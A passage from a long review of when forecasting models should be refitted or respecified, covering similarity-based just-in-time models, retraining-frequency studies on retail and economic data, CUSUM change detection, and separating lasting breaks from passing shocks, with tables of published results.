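Runs that start alike can end very differently. Lactate, for instance, can follow nearly the same path in two tanks for several days, then rise in one and fall in the other. An average of such runs would match neither outcome. Peng and colleagues therefore retrieve the five most similar runs, divide them into groups, and adjust a separate copy of a neural network to each group. They rank the resulting forecasts by how well each copy reproduces the first three days.

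This didn't help much by itself. Compared with a single network trained on all the runs, it reduced the error for five quantities and increased it for four. A redesigned network combined with the same retrieval method did better on six of the nine, and on eight when it also learned from Raman estimates. But Peng and colleagues didn't test the redesigned network without retrieval, so the gain may come from the redesign. The improvements tended to be larger for quantities whose paths diverged more, but with nine quantities this link was not statistically significant. Producing the forecasts with retrieval also took about 1,000 seconds of computation, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for the single network.

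### Tests on the economy

Marcellino and colleagues forecast 14 monthly US economic series one month ahead from January 1980 to April 2017, weighting past months by their similarity to the present. Their measures of similarity included recent changes in the series being forecast, oil prices, interest rates and housing starts (the number of new homes builders have started).

Their formula can also weight by date, so the results allow a fairly direct comparison of similarity with recency. The table shows mean squared forecast errors divided by that of a model with one past value and fixed coefficients, so numbers below 1 mean a smaller error than that model's. The last column is for an ordinary autoregression that can use more past values.

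| Series | Weights by date | Weights by similarity in housing starts | More past values, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Unemployment | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Industrial production | 1.55 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Real personal income | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consumer prices | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Producer prices | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.98 |

Choosing past cases by similarity in housing starts gave better forecasts of jobs and output than choosing the most recent cases, but worse forecasts of prices, probably because the state of the housing market indicates little about next month's inflation. However, adding more past values did about as well as similarity or better in every row.

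Some version of the similarity approach had the lowest error for 10 of the 14 series. This result overstates the approach's advantage, because Marcellino and colleagues tried about 40 similarity-based versions and only ten alternatives, and a forecaster would have had to choose among them in advance. The best version differed significantly from the one-value model for only five series.

The gains were larger in recessions, as the theory predicts. Averaging the most similar past months cut the squared error for payroll growth by 69% compared with the one-value model. But repeating the latest month's growth cut it by 65%, so most of this gain did not require searching for similar cases.

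Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2017), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in Times of Crises*, use similar past periods to correct a standard model's forecast instead of refitting the model. They compare the last few months of a series with every earlier stretch of the same length and select the closest matches. They then average the errors that the standard model made just after those matches and add the result to the current forecast. This resembles the correction that adds back the latest error, but it uses errors from similar episodes instead.

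During the recession of 2007 to 2009, most of the matches came from the recessions of the 1980s. With house prices as an additional guide, the forecasts from 1990 to 2015 were significantly better than those of standard linear models for 60% of the series. The method didn't help with hourly earnings, which lack persistent patterns to match.

### The financial crisis as a guide to 2020

In *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020) chose one precedent by judgement, the period from early 2008 to the third quarter of 2011. They estimated US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2020 with the information available at the end of April, before the release of the first official figure, which was −4.8% at an annual rate. They fitted a range of models to each of six monthly indicators, using either the long record or only the 2008–2011 period.

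| Indicator | Average estimate, long record | Average estimate, 2008 to 2011 only |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3% | −4.2% |
| Employment | +2.0% | −0.6% |
| Corporate credit spread | −0.4% | +1.2% |
| Stock market volatility | −0.3% | −7.6% |
| Purchasing managers' survey | +2.1% | −0.7% |
| Financial conditions | +3.0% | −0.6% |

The crisis data improved five of the six estimates and reduced the average error from 5.6 to 3.6 percentage points. The credit spread was the exception. It had been central to the financial crisis, but credit conditions deteriorated much less in 2020.

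The same precedent was misleading about the recovery. Foroni and colleagues also corrected their forecasts for later quarters by adding the errors the models had made at the same horizons after 2008, when output recovered more slowly than the models had forecast. With industrial production or employment as the indicator, the corrected forecasts showed GDP remaining below its pre-pandemic level beyond the end of 2022. Without the correction, nearly all the models based on industrial production correctly predicted that GDP would return to that level during 2021. The financial crisis and the pandemic were similar in the size of the initial fall, but they differed in their causes and recoveries.

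### When the store misleads

A search for the nearest case always finds one, even if no past case resembles the present. Suppose unemployment in the retailer's example had risen by 10 points instead of 2. The recession year would still be far from the present, but its share of the weight would rise to 92% because every other year would be even further away. The forecaster can set a maximum distance and use a model fitted to all the data when no case falls within it, but those data don't include such conditions either.

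Averaging the predictions of several methods is a safer remedy. Khuat and colleagues averaged four methods, including the three in the table above. For cell line B, the average was more accurate than any single method for all three quantities. For the familiar recipe, it cut the ammonium error to 7.8% but predicted lactate less accurately than full retraining did. Averaging protects against one bad set of neighbours, but not against conditions missing from every method's training data.

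A store of past cases also goes out of date if nobody adds to it. When Khuat and colleagues stopped adding new measurements during the run with cell line A, the just-in-time model's error rose from 5% to 18% for glucose and from 2% to 35% for lactate. A frozen model trained on all 34 runs had a lactate error of 20%, so using 30 outdated neighbours was worse for lactate than using the whole outdated record. Adding measurements regularly solves this only if true outcomes arrive quickly.

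Old cases may also be at a different level. For example, a shop's sales from ten years ago can't be used directly in a forecast if the shop has since doubled in size. One of Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong's matching methods addresses this by comparing how far each month lies from the average of its own stretch of months. But this method ignores the level even when it matters, as it does when unemployment is already very high.

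Distance becomes less informative as the number of inputs grows. Suppose only one input matters and the rest are independent noise. On the input that matters, a good match has the same value as the present case, and a bad match is 3 standard deviations away. With ten noise inputs, the bad match is closer overall about one time in five. With 100, it is closer about 40% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Raman spectra have thousands of inputs, but the problem is less severe than this calculation suggests because neighbouring inputs move together.

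The usual remedy is to compare cases on fewer inputs or to give the important inputs more weight. Marcellino and colleagues use a single variable at a time. Peng and colleagues assign a weight of 0.9 to the quantity they want to forecast and 0.01 to each of the other original measurements. They set these weights by hand and acknowledge that other values might work better. Learning the weights from the data requires many past cases, but just-in-time models are most attractive when there are few.

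The last problem is a form of carry-over. A shock drops out of a 12-month window after a year, but it stays in a store of past cases indefinitely and can affect forecasts whenever current conditions look similar. Suppose a shop's sales fall by half in 2026 because of roadworks outside. The closest match may be the spring of 2020, when sales fell by half and stayed low for months. The model would then predict a long slump, even though the roadworks will end in two weeks.

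An input for the cause of the fall, such as whether the government has ordered shops to close, would distinguish the two cases, but someone has to think of that input and record it. A forgetting factor reduces the weight of 2020, but also that of every other old case, including the useful ones. Deleting the lockdown months prevents the false match but leaves the shop with no precedent for the next lockdown.

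## The case for updating seldom, or only when the evidence pays for it

Some forecasters think most models need attention only a few times a year, whereas those who use just-in-time models fit a new one for every prediction. They argue that every update takes computing and staff time, changes forecasts that other people have already planned around, and may fit the model to noise. In their view, an update is worthwhile only if it improves the forecasts enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

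### What a routine update buys

The main source for this view is Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*. They noted that forecasters usually update single-series models at every review, both choosing the model's form again and re-estimating its parameters. In theory, this lets the model react quickly to structural breaks. They argued that much of this updating may make no difference in practice, while it requires more computation and makes forecasts less stable.

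*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) summarises tests on monthly series from M4, a forecasting competition that drew on many fields, and on daily Walmart sales from its successor, M5. Choosing the model form less often gave similar or better accuracy, took much less computing time and could make the forecasts steadier.

Steady forecasts matter because people act on them. If a shop's forecast for December goes from 1,000 boxes to 1,300 and then down to 1,050 in successive weeks, its supplier may hire extra staff and then have to cancel their shifts, even if the last forecast is accurate.

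### Retail models left alone for months

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, extended the question to global models, which learn from many series together. He used 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales from M5 and 15,053 weekly series of mostly online sales from VN1, a 2024 competition. He tested ten models, ranging from linear regression and decision trees to neural networks, though two ran only on the weekly data. He retrained them on an expanding window, at intervals from one week to a year, and tested each schedule over one year.

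| | Daily Walmart sales | Weekly online sales |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast horizon | 28 days | 13 weeks |
| Most frequent retraining | Every week | Every week |
| Best interval for central forecasts | 3 to 4 weeks | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Best interval for forecast ranges | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The best intervals are typical values across the series, and Zanotti could identify them only afterwards. The choice of interval hardly affected the central forecasts. Except for CatBoost, a decision-tree method, models that Zanotti never retrained had errors less than 5% higher than those of models retrained every week. On the weekly data, retraining less often significantly improved accuracy.

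Forecast ranges worsened more. On the daily data, their error rose steadily as the time between retrainings grew, reaching at most about 5% or 6%. The difference was not statistically significant when Zanotti retrained the models every month or two.

Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, and never retraining cut it by about 90%. The savings were smaller for neural networks on the daily data, about 50% at most. For daily forecasts at a retailer of Walmart's size, Zanotti estimated an average computing cost of about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none. These are small sums for such a company, so the argument for retraining less often depends mainly on how little accuracy the company would lose. The savings matter more to companies that average the forecasts of several models, since they have to retrain every model. Zanotti (2025), in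 *The cost of ensembling*, found that retraining less often had little effect on the accuracy of these averages either, particularly for central forecasts.

Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured stability by how much the forecast for a given date changed when the forecast origin moved forward one step. With less retraining, the global models' central forecasts stayed as stable or became more stable. By contrast, two single-series methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, gave steadier but less accurate forecasts the less often Zanotti refitted them.

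Zanotti's explanation is that a model trained on many series is less sensitive to new data from any one of them. A single-series model may have to estimate its parameters from two years of one product's sales, so the estimates are noisy and describe only that product. The global models used more than 20 million daily observations to learn a shared rule, such as how strongly sales over the past four weeks predict sales next week. Even without retraining, these models take the latest sales as inputs, so a product's forecast falls when its sales drop.

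This advantage disappears when the shared rule changes. A lockdown affects thousands of products at once, and a global model then applies the same outdated rule to all of them.

### When is a new model worth its cost?

Katz leads a data science team at Airbnb, the home rental company. Katz proposes that forecasters should respecify a model when the loss they expect to avoid is larger than the cost of the change:

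qKc > C

- q is the probability that the current form is wrong in a way that matters for decisions.
- K is the number of future periods over which the wrong form would do damage.
- c is the loss per period that a new form would avoid if the current one is wrong.
- C is the cost of respecifying, including computing, staff time, checks and the disruption from changed forecasts.

Suppose a retailer loses $2,000 a month through bad orders if its model has the wrong form. It expects to use the model for another 12 months, and a new one costs $6,000 to build and check. Replacing the model can save at most $24,000 before that cost, so the retailer should respecify if q, the probability that the form is wrong, is above 25%. At 10% the expected saving is $2,400 and the retailer should keep its current model, while at 40% the expected saving is $9,600 and the new model is worth its cost.

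The answer also depends on how long the change lasts. If the cause will disappear in three months, K is 3 and a new model can save at most $6,000, so the retailer should keep its current model even if it is certain that model's form is wrong.

The value of c is the loss with the old form minus the loss with the form the forecaster would actually replace it with, so a hasty replacement can make c negative.

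A fixed schedule is a special case of the rule. If evidence against every model builds up at the same steady rate, q reaches the threshold after the same number of months each time. The rule can improve on a good schedule only if some models go out of date faster than others, or at irregular times.

### A test on 47,982 series

Katz tested the idea on 47,982 monthly M4 series, forecasting three months ahead from 36 successive origins. The candidates were up to 12 forms of exponential smoothing, with and without a trend or a seasonal pattern. Katz refitted the parameters every month and varied only how often to reselect the form. The table compares each policy with monthly reselection.

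| When Katz chose the form again | Relative error | Relative computing time | Choices per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 1.0000 | 1.00 | 36 |
| Every 4 months | 1.0000 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Every 8 months | 1.0006 | 0.17 | 5 |
| Every 12 months | 1.0022 | 0.11 | 3 |
| On evidence, or after 8 months | 1.0022 | 0.28 | 5.1 |
| Never | 1.0087 | 0.06 | 1 |

Never changing the model's form raised the error by only 0.87%, so no updating policy could have reduced it much. Choosing the form again every eight months achieved about 93% of that small reduction with a sixth of the computing time. The schedules also made forecasts steadier, but only by about 6% on Katz's measure.

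These results are consistent with Zanotti's finding that single-series models lose accuracy when forecasters refit them less often, because Katz's models still got new parameters every month. Only the choice of model form could be postponed.

The policy based on evidence works as follows. Every six months, the forecaster:

1. refits the current form on the first 24 months of a 36-month window and forecasts the other 12;
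2. does the same with every alternative form;
3. switches to the best alternative if its error is lower by more than a set threshold.

At a horizon of three months, switching forms when the evidence passes a threshold, and choosing again anyway after eight months without a change, did slightly worse than the plain eight-month schedule. When the evidence triggered a switch, the new forecasts had an average scaled error of 0.714, compared with 0.687 for the schedule. With the lowest threshold, the error was up to 3.4% higher than with monthly selection. These results are direct evidence that an update can fit a model to noise. Twelve months is a short test, and the best of many alternatives will often win it by luck.

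The policy did better at longer horizons, where the error from a wrong trend has more time to grow. On the 38,134 series long enough for forecasts 18 months ahead, its error was 0.4% lower than that of the eight-month schedule. This difference is far too consistent to be chance, but the policy took about 70% more computing time. Choosing the form every four months takes about as much computing time as the policy, and the policy's error was only 0.2% lower. Katz chose the thresholds using the same data, so the ranking of policies is exploratory.

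The tracking signal is an older approach that takes less computation. It divides a smoothed average of recent errors by a smoothed average of their absolute size. A value near 1 or −1 means the forecasts keep missing in the same direction. In Katz's test, the signal triggered about nine choices per series and did no better than making nine choices at regular intervals. The signal starts at 1 or −1 after every reset, so three misses in the same direction are enough to trigger a new choice. If errors are random, any three in a row will have the same direction a quarter of the time.

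The hardest part of using the rule is estimating q. Standard selection criteria measure how well a form fits past data, with a penalty for complexity. In Katz's simulations of drifting series, evidence based on these criteria had a correlation of only 0.03 with later forecast errors. The error gap on held-out months had a correlation of 0.34, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

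### When to refit

Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, applies the same reasoning to refitting. The forecaster keeps the working model frozen and runs a second copy, the shadow model, which learns from every new observation. The regret in a period is the amount by which the shadow model's forecasts score better than the working model's, or zero if they don't. The forecaster refits the working model when the expected regret from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of refitting.

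To estimate that regret, Katz measures the distance between the parameter estimates of the frozen model and the shadow model. This distance grows even without drift, because the shadow model keeps learning, so Katz subtracts the normal growth for a frozen model of that age.

In simulations of a simple regression, Katz compared this approach with refitting on a fixed calendar and with CUSUM, a change detector from the 1950s. CUSUM keeps a running total of unusually large errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Here it monitored the gap between the two models' scores. Katz tuned both alternatives on separate simulated data. The 72 settings combined three types of change, four frequencies of change and six refitting costs. Total cost is the cost of all the refits plus the regret.

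| Rule for refitting | Settings in which it beat the calendar | Settings in which it beat CUSUM | Average cost against the calendar | Average cost against CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted distance passes a tuned threshold | 72 of 72 | 58 of 72 | −32% | −2.5% |
| Estimated regret exceeds the refitting cost | 67 of 72 | 6 of 72 | −20% | +16% |

The second row shows the cost rule, which CUSUM, a much older detector, beat in almost every setting. The simpler threshold in the first row was only slightly better than CUSUM, and when Katz set a much lower refitting cost, it won only 26 of the 72 settings. The simulations are good evidence for monitoring a model instead of retraining it on a fixed schedule, but not for choosing Katz's formula over older detectors. The approach also requires constant updates to the shadow model, so it reduces the work of checking and deploying new models more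 than it reduces computing.

Katz adds an example from Airbnb, using two years of confidential weekly data on how far ahead guests book. After a payment-policy shock on 26 January 2024, a refit was due on 8 March under the rule, 16 weeks before the next one on the half-yearly schedule. Katz puts the total loss over the two years at 3.33 units with the rule and 9.33 with the schedule. Katz calculated these losses by counting a third of a unit for every week with an outdated model after the shock and two thirds for every unnecessary refit, not by measuring forecast errors.

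### Retraining on an alarm at a bank

Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, tested a similar idea on data from the Dutch bank ING. The bank forecasts how much processor capacity and memory its machines will need over the next two weeks, and it retrains its models every month. The researchers compared this monthly schedule with retraining only after a detector found a change, using 16 series from eight machines over about nine months of 2023.

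The detector monitors the data, not the forecast errors. It compares features of the latest two weeks, such as the variance and the correlation between successive values, with the same features of an eight-week reference period, and raises an alarm if they differ unusually much. The model is due for retraining on all available data at the end of any week with an alarm.

This cut retrainings by 50% to 67%. Accuracy barely suffered on seven of the machines (14 series), where the error fell for seven series, rose for six and stayed the same for one, with an average drop of about 0.9%. On the eighth machine, the error rose by 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory.

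The load on that machine often changed suddenly and briefly. After each alarm, the detector pauses until it has enough data for a new reference period, and it missed a change that came during the pause. One retraining also came so soon after a change that the model had little new data to learn from. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues recommend regular retraining for machines like this one and retraining after alarms for the rest.

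A model that was never retrained kept a fairly constant error on most processor series, so delaying retraining would have done little harm there. But its error in forecasting memory use rose gradually on five of the eight machines.

### Refit, respecify or hold at Airbnb

Katz, in *How we knew COVID was over*, describes how Airbnb's forecasters came to treat "retraining" as three separate decisions. If a miss is within the model's normal range of error, they hold, which usually means waiting for the next scheduled refit. If the forecasts keep missing in the same direction and newer data don't help, they respecify the model. Otherwise they refit it. Katz still considers refitting the right choice in most cycles, and warns mainly against extra refits in response to a surprise.

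A couple of years ago, Airbnb's forecasters refitted a model ahead of schedule when a large event brought a wave of early bookings in one market. The model treated the unusual quarter as the new level. The next two forecasts were too high, and the problem ended only when the event dropped out of the training window. If the forecasters had waited for the next scheduled refit, the training data would have included the quarters after the event, which would have reduced the event's influence.

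A shock's effect on a model can also persist through many refits. During the pandemic, the timing of cancellations changed in a way that Airbnb had never seen, and one of its models came to include an assumption about the change. Guests' behaviour later returned to normal, but the assumption remained because refits updated only the model's parameters. Each refit looked like routine maintenance, and the team found the problem only after the forecasts had been off in the same direction for a long time. They had to respecify the model to remove the assumption.

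The third case used a pooled model, which drew on similar markets with long, stable histories to make estimates for markets with little data. After 2020, some markets recovered quickly while others stayed flat for several quarters. The model pulled the estimates for all of them towards an average that fit none of them. Refitting on new data made the estimates swing from quarter to quarter, and the error over the recovery was about three times its pre-pandemic level.

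The team then switched the model's training data to neighbouring markets and markets with a similar recovery, much like the just-in-time approach. On held-out data from the recovery, this cut the error by a little over half compared with refitting. Katz also reports that the error came within "a couple of points" of its old level. This presumably means percentage points, because halving an error three times the old level still leaves it at about one and a half times that level.

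Respecifying a model can also be an overreaction. When a currency swing disrupted one forecast for a couple of months, the team first wanted to build a new model. Instead, they widened the existing model's priors to allow for larger movements and kept its structure until the disturbance passed.

The error figures for the pooled model are the only measured results in this account, and Airbnb has not published the data behind them. The account gives no error figures for the event or the cancellations. Katz labels the chart of a refit on a one-off spike as synthetic and doesn't say whether the other charts show real data. This is also an employee's account of cases Airbnb chose to publish, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

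Katz believes the three-way decision would have prevented the failed refit of the pooled model, but that may be hindsight. Two signs pointed to a structural problem. One was that fresh data made the forecasts worse, which the team learned by refitting. The other, misses in the same direction, takes time to become convincing, because an unbiased forecast with independent errors will miss in the same direction four quarters in a row one time in eight.

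### What calm data leave out

Zanotti acknowledges that the results come from data without much drift and warns that they may not hold elsewhere. The Walmart data end in 2016, and the test on online sales covers only the last year of the 2020–2024 data.

Averages over thousands of series can also hide serious failures. Suppose 1% of the series have a lasting break and their errors double because nobody retrains the model. The average error would rise by only 1%, less than the differences that Zanotti considers harmless. A break in all the series at once would be obvious only if it fell within the test year. If such breaks happen once in 20 years, a one-year test has a 95% chance of missing them.

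To address this, Katz simulated 600 series for each of several kinds of shock. The table shows which policy for choosing the model form was most accurate for each kind.

| Simulated shock | Most accurate policy | Error relative to choosing the form every month |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting shift in level, by 30% or 80% | Choose the form every month | 1.00 |
| Unusual period of six months | Never change the form | 0.94 |
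| Outliers in 3% of months | Change it only on evidence | 0.89 |
| Outliers in 10% of months | Change it only on evidence | 0.92 |

Keeping the model's form unchanged reduced the error after a passing shock, because a form chosen on distorted data is often a bad one, but it was better to choose again at once after a lasting shift. The evidence-based policy did worse than the eight-month schedule after level shifts, because requiring evidence delayed the choice of a new form.

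Supporters of infrequent updates can reply that forecasters don't have to follow the schedule in a crisis. Katz recommends a sparse schedule with exceptions when the evidence justifies them. This approach depends on how quickly a forecaster can recognise a lasting break.

In April 2020, forecasters hardly needed a detector to know that their models were wrong. In Katz's rule, q was close to 1 but K was unknown. For the retailer in the earlier example, a new model would have been worth its cost if the change lasted more than three months, but nobody knew whether it would.

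## Can a lasting change be told from a passing shock in time?

To recognise a lasting change, a forecaster has to detect that the series has changed and then judge whether the change will last. Statisticians have good tools for detecting changes, but judging whether one will last is much harder because a passing shock can produce the same data as a lasting change until the shock ends.

### How a change detector works

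CUSUM, the detector that Katz's refitting rules had to compete with, is short for "cumulative sum". A forecaster can use it to watch for a fall in sales as follows:

1. Measure the standard deviation of the forecast errors in a calm period.
2. Each month, subtract sales from the forecast and divide by that standard deviation. Call the result z. It is positive when sales are below the forecast.
3. Add z to a running sum and subtract an allowance k, usually 1/2. If the sum is negative, reset it to zero.
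4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

As a formula, the sum is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

A second sum with the signs reversed detects rises. In the example below, the forecast is always 100, the standard deviation is 10 and the threshold is 4.

| Month | Sales | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 96 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 108 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 78 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
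| 5 | 84 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 79 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

Average sales fell to about 80 in month 4, and the alarm came in month 6.

The allowance depends on the size of change the forecaster wants to catch. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the general form of CUSUM. Each step adds the logarithm of the latest error's probability after the change divided by its probability before the change. For normal errors and a shift of d standard deviations, this logarithm is dz − d²/2, where z is the standardized error. With d = 1 it is z − 1/2, so the usual allowance of 1/2 suits a shift of one standard deviation. In *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) avoid choosing a size by using an algorithm equivalent to running a detector for every possible size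 at once.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table gives averages for independent normal errors and an allowance of 1/2, and the delays include the first month of the shift.

| Threshold | Time to a false alarm | Months to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Months to detect a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 28 years | 8.4 | 3.3 |
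| 5 | 78 years | 10.4 | 4.0 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 delays the alarm for a large shift by only two months and makes false alarms about 25 times rarer. Small shifts, however, take most of a year to detect at the higher thresholds. Even at a threshold of 4, a retailer that monitors 1,000 products would get about three false alarms a month.

In practice, errors are rarely independent and normally distributed, so forecasters can also set the threshold by simulation. *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) resamples data from periods with no change and picks the threshold that gives the desired average time to a false alarm.

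A low false-alarm rate isn't always the right goal. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) argue in a Bank of England working paper, *A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy*, that common tests put so much weight on avoiding false alarms that they often miss forecast breakdowns in small samples. Their procedure takes into account the consequences of a missed break for policymakers.

### Monitoring errors instead of the series

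*Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors* (Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov, 2025) recommends running the detector on forecast errors, as in the example above, rather than on the series itself. The forecasting model has already accounted for the trend and the seasons, so the errors are simpler to monitor. The alternative is to fit one model to the data before a possible change and another to the data after it, which takes at least a year of data from after the change if the series has a yearly pattern.

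Monitoring errors can miss a lasting change when the model partly adapts to it. Suppose the average drops by 40 and the model predicts each month from the last with a coefficient of φ. The first error averages −40 and later ones average −40(1−φ), which is −20 if φ is 0.5 and −4 if φ is 0.9. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, an average error of −4 is smaller in size than the allowance, so the sum no longer tends to rise after the first month.

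Grundy and colleagues see no need for an alarm if a model has fully adjusted to a change, which is reasonable for forecasts one month ahead. But with φ at 0.9, a forecast for a year later would still be 29 too high, because the model's forecasts move back toward the series' old average. A detector that checks only next-month errors can therefore miss a break that makes the forecasts for an annual plan badly wrong.

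### What an alarm leaves open

By month 6 of the example, the shop may have lost a fifth of its customers for good, or roadworks outside may have reduced sales for three months. The sum is 4.4 in both cases. If sales return to 100 in month 7, it falls to 3.9, and if they stay at 80, it rises to 5.9. The alarm is good evidence that something changed in month 4, but it doesn't indicate whether sales will recover in month 7.

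Further low months are evidence that the change will last, but how strong depends on how long passing shocks usually take to end. Let q be the probability, at the time of the alarm, that the change is permanent. Suppose a passing shock has the same chance r of ending in any month. If sales are still low m months later, the probability that the change is permanent has risen to

q / (q + (1−q)(1−r)ᵐ)

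The table starts from even odds.

| Further low months | Passing shocks last 2 months on average | Passing shocks last 10 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 89% | 58% |
| 6 | 98% | 65% |
| 12 | Over 99% | 78% |
| 24 | Over 99% | 93% |

A few months are enough to tell a lasting change from a passing shock if passing shocks are usually short. But if they often last most of a year, three more low months barely help to distinguish the two. A better detector wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the forecaster knows without error whether sales are still low. In 2020 nobody had a good estimate of r for a pandemic.

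Forecasters can learn the shape of a change sooner than its duration. *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques* studied the old problem of telling a change in trend from a change in level for routine forecasts of product demand. Suppose a forecast is suddenly 10 too high. The old model's next error will be about 0 if the cause was a one-off outlier, 10 again if it was a level shift, and 20 if it was a break in trend.

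Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, give the first month with a large forecast error its own dummy variable and forecast again. If the next error is also large and has the same sign, they test whether a single step or a new trend can replace the dummies for both months.

In simulations where the trend broke after 80 observations, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate caught more than 90% of breaks at the first observation after the break when the trend changed by at least four noise standard deviations per period. When the trend changed by at least two, the test needed two observations to reach that detection rate, because the second forecast error is twice as large as the first.

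Castle and colleagues then applied the procedure to UK consumer prices, whose annual inflation peaked above 9% in late 2022. They found several breaks in trend, most of which they could identify after two large errors. One set of forecasts stayed fairly accurate for 16 months, through the peak and the slowdown. They made these forecasts afterwards, but used only the data available at each date. Each forecast held only until the next break. The procedure can't distinguish a six-month shock in its second month from a permanent level shift, because the two look the same at that point.

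### How much a few observations help

In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested how forecasts recover after a break. They work at Nixtla, a forecasting software company, and used its tool for generating artificial data. They simulated five sets of 300 monthly series with 144 observations each, then generated the same series again with one lasting level shift, three times the typical standard deviation of a series. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions, so only the break can cause any difference in error.

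The table shows the added error on a scale where 1 is roughly the error of repeating the value from a year earlier.

| Position of the break | Repeating last year's value | Exponential smoothing | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break (total error) | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | +0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 36 months before | +0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | +0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
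| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months after | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

Exponential smoothing needed more than one monthly observation after the break, but fewer than six, to recover most of its accuracy. With one, its error was almost three times the normal level. With six, it was less than a fifth above normal. The error was still slightly above normal six years later, probably because the software fits the method to the whole record, including the break.

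The neural network was the most accurate method when there was no break, but the least accurate just after one. It forecasts from only the last 18 values, so an older break hardly affects it, but after a recent break its input mixes values from before and after the change in level. The method that repeats last year's value recovers completely after 12 months, because every value it copies then comes from after the break.

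The last row shows the damage from a break that no method could have predicted. The damage is smaller than in the row above only because the break affects 12 of the 18 forecast months instead of all 18. Allowing for this, having the first observation after a break reduced the damage for exponential smoothing by roughly a quarter.

All the shifts in this test were permanent, so it doesn't measure how much a method carries passing shocks into later forecasts. It also couldn't penalize the fastest method for reacting to a temporary change.

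### Visitors to Australia and pedestrians in Melbourne

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, tested several methods on two series in which the shock eventually ended. One is the monthly number of short-term visitors to Australia, which closed its borders in March 2020. Only 2,250 visitors arrived that April, and arrivals stayed near zero until late 2021. The borders officially reopened in February 2022.

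Forecasts made at the end of each year from 2019 to 2022 covered the next 12 months. The adaptive models were exponential smoothing and ARIMA. The intervention model added two terms to an ARIMA model, one for the drop in level from March 2020 and one for a steady rise from October 2021.

| Year forecast | Arrivals | Adaptive models | Intervention model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Collapsed in March | Predicted a normal year | Predicted a normal year |
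| 2021 | Near zero until late in the year | Followed the collapse and predicted very low arrivals | Relatively good |
| 2022 | Recovered | Roughly flat, so too low | Much too high |
| 2023 | Kept recovering | Predicted a rise, with exponential smoothing much closer | Much better than for 2022 |

Arrivals were slightly higher in the last three months of 2021. The adaptive models gave these months little weight, whereas the intervention model estimated the slope of the recovery from them alone. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar fitted their models to logarithms, so a straight line means constant percentage growth, and small errors in the growth rate compound. After ten months, arrivals would be 14 times as high if they grew by 30% a month and 58 times as high if they grew by 50%. Three noisy observations are too few to tell these rates apart.

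The intervention model also had the advantage of hindsight. Both of its terms end after October 2022, a date that Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar could only have chosen afterwards.

Their other series is the average number of pedestrians per day at 25 sensors in Melbourne, which had six lockdowns of 5 to 111 days in 2020 and 2021. Here they refitted the models every week and forecast seven days ahead. ARIMA forecast badly in the first few weeks of the first lockdown. In the later lockdowns, its forecasts were wrong for only a day or two before it adjusted.

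A dummy variable for the lockdown dates slightly improved the forecasts, except around the first lockdown. Many people had begun staying home before it started and were reluctant to return to the city after it ended. The dummy used the actual dates, which assumes that the forecaster knew up to a week ahead when a lockdown would begin or end.

The two tests differ in forecast horizon and in how often new data arrive. A model that needs three observations to adjust takes three days to do so in Melbourne but three months with the visitor figures. The longest lockdown allowed about 15 weekly refits, whereas the visitor models got new data only once a year. The Melbourne forecaster also had an easier task, since they only had to predict whether the lockdown would last another week. At the end of 2021, someone planning hotel capacity had to predict whether the borders would open within the next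 year.

These results come mainly from plots. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar published no table of errors, and each test follows a single series through one pandemic. They argue that accuracy alone can't rank the methods, because some, such as marking the shock as missing, are designed to forecast what would have happened without the shock.

Heidrich and colleagues report forecast errors for short horizons. In one of their tests, a building's electricity load jumps by 2 kilowatts in July and either returns to normal in December or stays high until the test ends in May. They forecast the load 24 hours ahead by adding a small regression to a typical daily profile, and they either keep the profile fixed or update it. The errors are scaled so that 1 is the error of repeating the load from a week earlier.

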